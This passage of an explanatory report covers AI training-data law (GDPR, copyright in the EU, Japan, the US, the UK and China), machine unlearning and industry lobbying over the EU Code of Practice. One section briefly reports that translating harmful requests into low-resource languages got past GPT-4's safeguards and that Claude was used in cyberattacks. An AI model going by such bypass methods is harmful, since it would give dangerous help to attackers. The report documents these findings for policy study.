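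If a tester asks Tarnwell's model about Piotr Zielak and it mentions the strokes without searching the web, it has probably memorised them. Memorisation is unlikely if the post appeared once in 50 trillion tokens, but much more likely if copies appeared on hundreds of other pages.

Whether the model is anonymous affects what happens after unlawful training. If it is, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, as long as that use involves no other personal data. If it isn't, the original breach may make later use unlawful too, so a French company that builds on the model should check how Tarnwell trained it. The EDPB also said that regulators can order a company to delete some of its training data or, if that isn't enough and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

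### Italy's case against OpenAI

The best-known European case on training data is Italy's against OpenAI. The Italian privacy regulator issued a temporary order against ChatGPT in 2023, continued to investigate, and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it. The fine also covered a lack of age checks and a data breach that OpenAI hadn't reported to the regulator. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was almost 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned.

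OpenAI appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The judgment doesn't bind regulators in other countries or establish that scraping for training is lawful across the EU. Since OpenAI now has its European base in Dublin, Ireland's regulator would normally lead any investigation of its more recent conduct.

### The data part of the Digital Omnibus

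In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The proposed article included an exception where other laws require consent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Commission also proposed an exemption for sensitive data left over in training sets and a narrower definition of personal data. These changes are in the data part of its Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation. The AI part, which delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, is already law.

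In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the new definition. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they thought the article on AI was unnecessary, but wanted clearer rules on balancing and objections if it stayed.

The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position several times. It rejected the article in its April draft, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The draft of 21 May still had no such article, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported new wording in the same draft that supported reliance on legitimate interest. This wording was probably in the recitals,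 which explain an EU law but are not binding in themselves. By September the Irish presidency of the Council had put the provision back as an article.

*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and settled on a 179-page text two weeks later. Article 88bis of that text lets companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the balancing test remains because the new article refers to the GDPR provision that contains it. People also have a right to object, whichever legal basis the company uses.

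The exemption covers only sensitive data that ends up in the training data incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it. If that isn't technically possible, the company must keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Information about the brother's strokes would fall under this exemption as long as Tarnwell wasn't looking for medical histories.

The Council kept the current definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymised data, such as records in which a code replaces each name. Under that article, the data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people in it. If the forum sold its posts to Tarnwell with the names removed, they might not be personal data for Tarnwell. But Tarnwell could probably find the brother's name by searching the web for a line of the poem, and then the posts would still be personal data.

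Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but their reasons differed. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had objected that an article on AI would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, and to anonymise it. Germany, by contrast, wanted to loosen the GDPR further. Its proposals would have reduced people's rights to information and correction from AI companies, according to noyb's *KI* (2026).

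Ministers defended the package mainly on economic grounds. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The recitals in *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a version of the proposal that the Council of the EU circulated in February, give a reason specific to AI: it depends on data, including personal data, at several stages of development, and it supports economic growth. The recitals add that companies must still meet all the other conditions for legitimate interest.

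noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that using personal data for AI would automatically be lawful, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for posts that are decades old. In its view the main beneficiaries would be the large American companies that already hold the most data. It adds that the safeguards in the article merely repeat duties that the GDPR already imposes.

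The claim that all such use would automatically be lawful goes too far, because a company could still fail the balancing test. According to ztfr.eu, the Commission's version also creates no presumption in favour of AI. But noyb is largely right about the safeguards. A right to object already exists wherever a company relies on legitimate interest, so repeating it adds nothing for most training. The existing right lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional right, so the Council's article looks weaker on this point. The Council's article could also influence how courts weigh a close case, since they would know that legislators had singled out AI for approval.

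The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating with the Council only after that. Its two lead negotiators disagree and have over 1,500 amendments to work through. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right EPP, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless they can use data. Tarnwell should therefore keep documenting its balancing test, which it needs under the current law and would still need under the Council's text.

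### Copying works for training

Since 2019 EU law has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. For works published online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. A common method is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit. Research organisations have a separate exception, which rights holders can't opt out of.

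The sister can't change the forum's robots.txt file because the operator controls it. She could write "no AI training" under her poem, but a crawler might not recognise it. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher court rejected a photographer's claim over an image copied in 2021, partly because the website's plain-language reservation was not machine-readable then.

Japan has had a broader exception since 2019. A company may copy works for data analysis, including commercial training, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings they express. Rights holders have no general opt-out. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for instance by copying a database the owner sells for data analysis. Under government guidance from 2024, it also doesn't cover training intended to make a model reproduce the creative expression in particular works.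 In Osaka, Tarnwell could therefore train a general chatbot on the poem, but not a model meant to reproduce the sister's verses.

US law has no specific exception for training, so courts apply "fair use", which weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the company took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies on training. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was highly transformative and therefore fair, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

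Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Damages for wilful infringement could have reached $150,000 per book, or $72 billion in total. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models, and it didn't license future training. After the rulings and the settlement, a company in the United States that buys and scans a book is in a much stronger legal position than one that downloads the same book from a pirate site. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on AI training, and better evidence of lost sales could change the result in a later case.

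British law allows text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in the UK generally needs permission. In 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception that rights holders could opt out of, like the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers objected, and only 3% of those who answered its online survey supported the proposal. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

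China regulates training data directly as well as through its copyright law, which has no specific exception for training. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The 2024 technical document that sets out the test questions for chatbots also requires providers to check a sample from each source and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, as Chinese regulators define it. If 60 posts in a sample of 1,000 from a forum fail, Tarnwell would have to exclude the whole forum. Providers must also keep records of what they collect and obey robots.txt, which lets website owners opt out much as they can in the EU. A national standard with similar rules took effect in November 2025.

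### One forum post in four places

The table assumes that the forum, the siblings and the company's training computers are all in the same place.

| | The brother's name | His strokes | His sister's poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Allowed if the company passes the three-step test | Banned unless an exception applies, and none clearly does | Allowed unless she or the forum has opted out |
| **Japan** | Allowed if the company makes its purpose known | Consent normally required | Allowed for a general model |
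| **United States** | Few restrictions | Few restrictions in most states | Probably fair use, but unsettled |
| **China** | Reasonable use allowed if the information is lawfully public | Separate consent required | No specific exception, and the company must obey robots.txt |

Of the four jurisdictions, Japan is the most permissive about training on the poem, but it is stricter about the information on the strokes. Its privacy law treats medical history as sensitive, and the exception for information that people publish about themselves doesn't apply when a sister publishes it. In January 2026 Japan's privacy regulator proposed dropping the consent requirement for data used only to produce statistics, which would include some AI development.

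The main US health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but not forums. California's privacy law largely exempts publicly available information. Washington state, where Tarnwell trains, is stricter. Its My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent for many uses of health data and covers anyone whose data a company collects in the state. The act exempts information that people have made public, but the brother didn't write the post, so the exemption might not apply.

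China's privacy law has no equivalent of legitimate interest. A company may make reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public, unless the person objects or the use would significantly affect them. Companies need separate consent to use health data.

The forum could be in Lyon and the training in Washington. US copyright law would then apply to the training, while the GDPR could still protect the brother if Tarnwell serves Europeans. Tarnwell's copyright policy under the AI Act would also have to respect the forum's opt-out. Moving the training to Japan would reduce Tarnwell's copyright problem with the poem, but not its data protection problem with the information about the brother's strokes.

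### The public summary of training data

The siblings may never find out that Tarnwell used the post. The EU's required public summary follows a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The provider describes the kinds of data and their approximate volume, names the large public datasets, and states whether it used licensed data, users' conversations or data generated by other models. It also describes how it handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. If it keeps training the model on new data and the changes are significant, it must update the summary at least every six months.

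The provider lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If Tarnwell's crawler copied pages from 30 million domains, its list would have 3 million entries, which could include a large newspaper but probably not a small forum. The summary doesn't list individual works or people, so even if the forum were listed, the sister couldn't tell whether Tarnwell had copied her poem.

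An outsider can check whether the summary covers each part of the template, but checking its accuracy requires access to the company's records, which the AI Office can demand. Website owners can also check their own server logs, which may show visits from Tarnwell's crawler.

### Taking data out of a trained model

Suppose a European regulator orders Tarnwell to remove the brother's data. Tarnwell can easily delete the post from its stored training data, but the model has already learned from it. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Each adjustment combines the effects of many documents, and later adjustments build on earlier ones. A 200-token post would make up four trillionths of the training data, and its influence would be spread across the model's trillion parameters.

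For the same reason, Tarnwell can't remove only the European data from its model. No set of parameters holds only what the model learned from that data. Deciding what counts as European data would also be hard, since a Pole living in Chicago may write in English about a brother in Gdańsk.

The surest way to remove the post's influence is to retrain the model without it, which would cost Tarnwell about $250 million. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed a cheaper method that a company has to adopt before training. The company divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, Tarnwell would have to retrain only one model, for about $12.5 million. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data, so the combination would probably perform worse than a single model trained on everything.

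Other methods adjust a finished model to suppress particular information. They cost far less but may leave the information in the model. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested several such methods and then compressed the models by storing their parameters less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after.

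Most companies would start with a filter that blocks certain answers. Tarnwell could add one within days and apply it only in Europe. The filter might also block answers to harmless questions about other people called Piotr Zielak, and it would leave the model unchanged. In a 2024 complaint, noyb reported that OpenAI had told a public figure it could not correct his date of birth in ChatGPT. OpenAI offered to block answers about him, but said this would block all information about him.

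Whether a filter satisfies an order depends partly on whether the model contains the data. In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions on the equivalent question in copyright law within a week of each other. In Getty's case against Stability AI, the High Court in London found that the image generator was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures. A regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that memorising them was copying that the text-and-data-mining exception didn't cover. The cases involved different models and evidence, so both findings could be correct. On the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks the lyrics from the output would still leave an unlawful copy in the model.

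Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition algorithms developed with its users' pictures, and South Korea's order against Alipay had a similar effect. Those orders covered specialised systems. Ordering Tarnwell to delete its main model over one forum post would probably be disproportionate, though a regulator would have a stronger case if the company had unlawfully used millions of medical records.

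For a single complaint, a realistic order would require Tarnwell to delete the stored post, filter answers about the brother, and leave the post out of its next model's training data. The last step is the most effective, because developers train new models regularly and omitting a document takes almost no effort. Tarnwell would also have to keep a record of the exclusion, or its crawler could copy the post again.

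An outsider can ask the model about the brother, but a refusal may show only that a filter is working. To check whether the data was removed, an auditor would need the list of excluded documents, access to the new training data, and a version of the model without the filter. If Tarnwell had released the old model openly, people would still have copies, and no order against Tarnwell could remove the data from those copies.

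## Giving policymakers evidence from deployment, and checking it

Outsiders can rarely inspect what went into a model, and they see little of what happens when people use it. A Kenyan regulator can type questions into Tarnwell's chatbot but can't see how many Kenyans use it, what they ask, or how often its safeguards fail in Swahili. Tarnwell can find all of this in its logs, but it has a stake in the rules officials base on such evidence.

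### What a developer can see

Usage by country is fairly easy to measure. A developer samples conversations, has a model sort them by task, estimates each user's country from their IP address, and publishes only the totals. Anthropic did this for Claude in its September 2025 Economic Index report. It divided each country's share of conversations by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 1% of that population and 3% of the conversations would score 3. Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. More than half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide.

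These figures cover one product, popular with programmers, and exclude countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In the same month, OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which found that adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. An official who saw only one company's figures might conclude from Anthropic's that AI hardly matters in poor countries, or from OpenAI's that those countries had nearly caught up.

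Developers can also see attempts at misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The victims could not have measured that share, because the attackers' instructions were in Anthropic's logs, and outsiders couldn't check it either. Security researchers complained that the report lacked technical traces, such as server addresses, that would help others look for the same attackers. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product, but it also used the episode to argue that defenders need models like Claude.

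Less is public about safeguards that fail in some languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of them, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but safety research has remained centred on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed almost 300 papers for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and found that even widely used languages other than English got little attention.

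A developer could fill this gap from its logs, but an overall average would hide the problem. Suppose Tarnwell's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Swahili, and 95% of those requests are in English. Tarnwell could truthfully report that it stops 98% of harmful requests across the two languages.

Companies also know how much they spend complying with conflicting rules, but the published figures are hard to use. In 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, estimated that EU digital regulation costs American companies up to $97.6 billion a year. Only about $2.2 billion of that was direct compliance cost, and much of the rest was possible fines and lost revenue. The study covers digital laws in general, so it doesn't isolate the added cost of differences between countries' AI rules. Tarnwell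 could produce better evidence by recording the staff hours and invoices for each legal duty and noting which work satisfied more than one government.

### From published data to election money

Publishing data is the most open way to inform governments, because rivals and academics can examine it. Anthropic released the country figures behind its report as a dataset. But the company still decides what to measure and can stop publishing a figure that becomes embarrassing.

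Governments usually publish a company's responses to public consultations too, alongside those of its critics. In the interview with The Regulatory Review, the lawyer Lee Tiedrich lists such responses first among the ways companies can inform policy.

Testimony lets legislators ask about what a company left out, provided the company sends someone who can answer. On 14 July 2026, Anthropic appeared before the European Parliament's internal market committee, where members asked about the security of its products, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The members had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy and objected when the company instead sent a technical employee who had joined in April, according to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*. An engineer may know more about the models than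 a policy head does, but usually can't make commitments for the company.

Companies in a drafting group comment on the wording of a rule before it is final. The public may see each draft without learning who asked for which change.

Private meetings are even harder to follow. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed at a closed lunch at the G7 summit that the United States lead a coalition on AI rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Germany makes some private lobbying visible by publishing papers that companies send to ministries and members of parliament. Companies also build relationships with governments by selling to them. Tiedrich mentions that several give the US government discounts on AI services, which may leave officials dependent on a company they are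 supposed to supervise.

Election spending gives officials no evidence to check, although US law requires much of it to be disclosed. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. The group wants one federal framework instead of state AI laws, and one of its early targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

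### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is an unusually well-documented case of companies helping to shape their own rules. The 13 experts who wrote it included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) puts the number of participants in the first drafting round at nearly 1,400.

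These participants did not have equal access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act gives model providers the leading role in drawing up codes of practice and everyone else a supporting role. Providers had their own workshops with the experts, as well as the meetings open to all participants. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the European Commission published the first draft of the code (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024).

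*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, gives the most detailed account of the process. It draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. It reports that about 350 organisations had no access to the provider workshops and did not receive the minutes they had been promised. They attended large online meetings, for which they submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. One participant said that people could react to speakers only with emojis. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by contrast, states that participants could comment during each meeting or in writing within two weeks.

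Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Developers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations involved, but they had repeated workshops with the people writing the text, while civil society had only one workshop of its own, after the third draft.

Critics also objected to the Commission's choice of consultants. The investigation found that all three firms that helped to run the process had ties to model providers. One, for example, had won a Microsoft partner award. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political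 problem. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised the written comments. Those summaries could shape a draft if the drafters didn't have time to read the comments themselves.

### What companies asked for, and what changed

Google set out its objections to the second draft in a two-page paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Google sent it to Germany's finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to the country's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle*, 2025). The third draft came out 22 days later.

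| Google's position in February 2025 | The third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Performance indicators should not prescribe how to reach a goal | No performance indicators at all |
| Checks on datasets from other parties should require only "reasonable efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers obeyed opt-outs, with no duty to check each work |
| Requirements to publish safety information are excessive | Publication only where necessary to assess and reduce risk |
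| The risk list should cover only risks that a provider can reduce in the model itself | A shorter required list, with other risks left for potential consideration |
| Outside risk assessments should not be compulsory | Still required before release, unless the model counts as safe enough |
| Copyright rules should have no effect outside the EU | No such limit for models sold in the EU |

Google got most of what it wanted on the first four points and little on the last two. This doesn't prove that Google's paper caused the changes. Google addressed it to a German ministry, and the drafters received hundreds of other responses. The drafters also gave legal reasons, saying, for instance, that they had limited publication to match the AI Act more closely.

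The evidence of influence is stronger for one risk, "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft both asked for it to move to the optional risks, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had used identical wording. The third draft moved it. The drafters said that other laws, or other parts of the Act, could deal better with some serious risks. Even if that reason was sincere, officials should not have counted the two requests as independent opinions, because the companies had co-ordinated.

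The third draft also dropped a measure that would have had companies record how many people and businesses use a model. The drafters said the Act didn't require it and that providers of closed models probably keep the figures anyway. The Commission can use those figures when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, so it lost a convenient source of evidence.

Civil-society groups objected most to the new risk list. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that the Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks, even where companies that build on a model have their own duties. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.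 Writers' groups objected to the softer copyright wording because authors often can't find out whether a company has used their books. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

The companies had further leverage because the Commission wanted their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. In April the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code (Euronews, 2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a few leading American companies then got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the debate. They argued that the Commission was conceding more than it needed to, because it could make the Code generally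 valid without signatures.

The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. A cross-party group of EU lawmakers protested at "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). CCIA still thought the burden disproportionate (IPWatchdog, 2025, *EU Publishes Code of Practice*). The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) found the Code simpler and closer to the law than early drafts but called its testing duties vague. The human-rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, called the final version more balanced than the earlier drafts but still thought private interests had come first.

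At least one late change to the code did not favour the companies. The final copyright chapter requires "appropriate" measures to inform rights holders about web crawlers, where the previous draft required "reasonable" ones, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Google signed the code despite reservations about its effect on European competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

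At least one dispute, over energy reporting, continued after the Code was final. Google's paper had called the draft's energy demands disproportionate. The AI Act requires providers to document how much energy they use to develop a model, and a member of the European Parliament later complained that the final Code exempts them from this duty in some circumstances. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) dates the resulting inquiry to 19 February 2026. The Ombudswoman has since asked the Commission to explain the apparent gap between the Act and the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

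### The push for industry-led standards

On 2 September 2026, nine days after the AI Office sent its first requests for information, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led safety standards in the EU. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that the two companies said industry practices could evolve quickly enough to deal with cybersecurity risks if governments oversaw them, and that this would also avoid a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safety work to keep up with rivals. Leading developers also wanted more co-ordination on how fast they build new models.

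Two weeks later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that they were considering a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. That body is FINRA, a private organisation that brokers fund and generally have to join. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight.

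FINRA is stricter than the word "self-regulatory" suggests, because it can fine or expel members and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules. An AI body that companies could leave at will, with no agency above it, would share FINRA's funding model but lack most of its power. The voluntary accord that developers signed with the White House that month is closer to such a body. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts the accord with the EU's approach.

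The EU already uses standards that industry helps to write, so the proposal is less of a change there than it may seem. The test is whether the Commission could still reject a standard and penalise a company that met it but broke the law. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts in several rounds, and its results suggest that specialists prefer setting standards with industry to letting industry regulate itself. When the panel rated ways to keep EU rules flexible, standard-setting with industry averaged 3.56. Its agreement with continued reliance on industry self-regulation averaged only 1.95.

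### Where developers disagree, and with whom they are talking

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a proposal for regulating the most capable models. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three want independent outsiders to test these models before release and the United States to take the lead.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the leaders of three AI companies disagree about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, with reviews that start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI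 wants an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that certifies countries and companies.

Developers also disagreed over California's SB 53. In August 2025, OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that sign the EU's Code as meeting the state's requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill the following month. Meta won't sign the Code, but its German subsidiary has been asking for the Code and the Commission's guidelines to be revised and harmonised, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026).

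Sometimes a company seems to tell different governments different things. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME revealed in 2023, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. The two positions are compatible, because GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. But a senator who had read the European paper could have asked where OpenAI would set the threshold for requiring a license.

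Google's position shifted more clearly. In February 2025 it told the German government that compulsory outside risk assessments "contradict the AI Act's risk-based approach". By July 2026 Hassabis was proposing outside reviews that could become compulsory. Models had become much more capable in those 17 months, which may be a good reason to change position. Hassabis also proposed a different reviewer, an industry-funded body under American supervision instead of assessors working to an EU code.

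Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked G7 leaders in June 2026 for an American-led coalition, and in September they argued for industry-led standards in the EU. Both proposals could lead to the same system, in which an American industry body writes the standards and Europe adopts them. An official in Brussels who hears only the second proposal should ask who would control the standards.

### Knowledge and capture

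The argument for listening to companies is that they know things rule-makers need to know. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the provisions vague. Someone with technical knowledge therefore had to supply the detail. A rule written without that knowledge can miss the danger or demand something impossible. Google, for instance, warned in its paper that detailed public reports on a model could help attackers. The risk is real, and the third draft lets companies remove such details before publishing.

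The argument against relying on them is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $6 million a year. That is 0.02% of Tarnwell's turnover, but 12% for a start-up with a turnover of $50 million. Tarnwell could publicly support the rule as a safety measure and gain from it even if it made nobody safer.

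Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it, and the record of the Code suggests this kind of capture. Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for fewer duties. If they had wanted to burden small rivals, they would have had little reason to oppose detailed requirements. Keeping competitors out is a more plausible worry about the proposed standards body, especially if its three founders set the membership fees and the tests.

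Nemitz and Oueslati add that companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply with it. They give the example of Google, which at first said it couldn't handle requests to delete search results under EU privacy law and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

Google's German subsidiary declared spending between €1.29 million and €1.3 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2026). The entry names nine lobbyists, one of whom ran the office of a member of the German parliament until November 2025. It also lists 29 memberships of associations and networks, many of which can lobby too. The EU transparency register listed 733 digital companies and associations in 2025, up from 565 in 2023, according to Xpert.Digital. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the companies' own declarations and put the sector's annual spending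 at €151 million, a third more than in 2023. In the United States, OpenAI declared $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta declared about $24 million.

Most of these totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, from copyright to data centres, and they depend on what the company chooses to count. They also don't show whether the lobbying worked, which researchers have tried to measure in other ways.

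The political scientist Heike Klüver (2013) used software to compare the positions of almost 2,700 interest groups with the European Commission's proposals on 56 issues, before and after consultation. Klüver found that success depended on how much information the whole coalition on one side of an issue supplied, how many citizens it represented and how much economic power it had. The method can cover many cases, but it detects only influence that is visible in the text. It would miss a company that persuaded the Commission never to propose a rule.

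Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues governments consider, 13 described direct advocacy, and nine described companies controlling information. Interviews can uncover influence that leaves no written trace, but 17 people's impressions aren't enough to determine how often that influence changes a law.

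Together these findings support listening to companies while limiting what they can do in private. Klüver's results suggest that coalitions gain influence by providing information, so a government that gets its facts from only one side should expect its policy to move towards that side's position. It could reduce this effect by publishing the minutes of provider workshops and showing every participant a new draft at the same time. The companies' knowledge would still reach the drafters, and others could challenge it. The EU promised to publish the minutes for the Code but, according to the campaigners' sources, did not.

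### Checking a submission

An official who receives a company's paper can ask:

- Can anyone inspect the data behind it?
- Does the claim run against the company's interest?
- Do rivals and independent tests agree?
- What did the company leave out?

Google's two-page paper to the German finance ministry is a useful example because the text is public.

The paper contains no data. Google wrote that reports every six months would keep "essential personnel" away from their work, but it didn't say how many people or hours this would take. It may have given more detail elsewhere, since the register shows it had sent the economy ministry a 102-page document a month earlier. The finance ministry also received a seven-page paper on the same day as the short one. An official there could have asked for the 102-page document.

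Each of the paper's main claims supports fewer duties or less disclosure for Google. The claims may still be true, but Google would have had a motive to make them even if they were false. An admission that one of the draft's safety measures had exposed a flaw in Google's own testing would have been more persuasive, because it would have run against Google's interest.

Some rivals agreed with Google, but Microsoft's matching wording shows that at least part of this agreement was co-ordinated. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, said that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, rather than regulation. The best independent check, which came after the third draft, was an Oxford report called *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. It compared the draft's safety measures with the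 public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Google DeepMind, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Companies are unlikely to publish policies they consider impossible, though a published policy doesn't prove that a company follows it.

The paper also leaves out facts that weaken its case. Google warned that disclosure would endanger trade secrets but didn't mention that the AI Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential. It described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although the chairs were independent experts the AI Office had selected. The drafters later pointed out that publishing safety frameworks and model reports was already common in the industry, which Google hadn't mentioned either.

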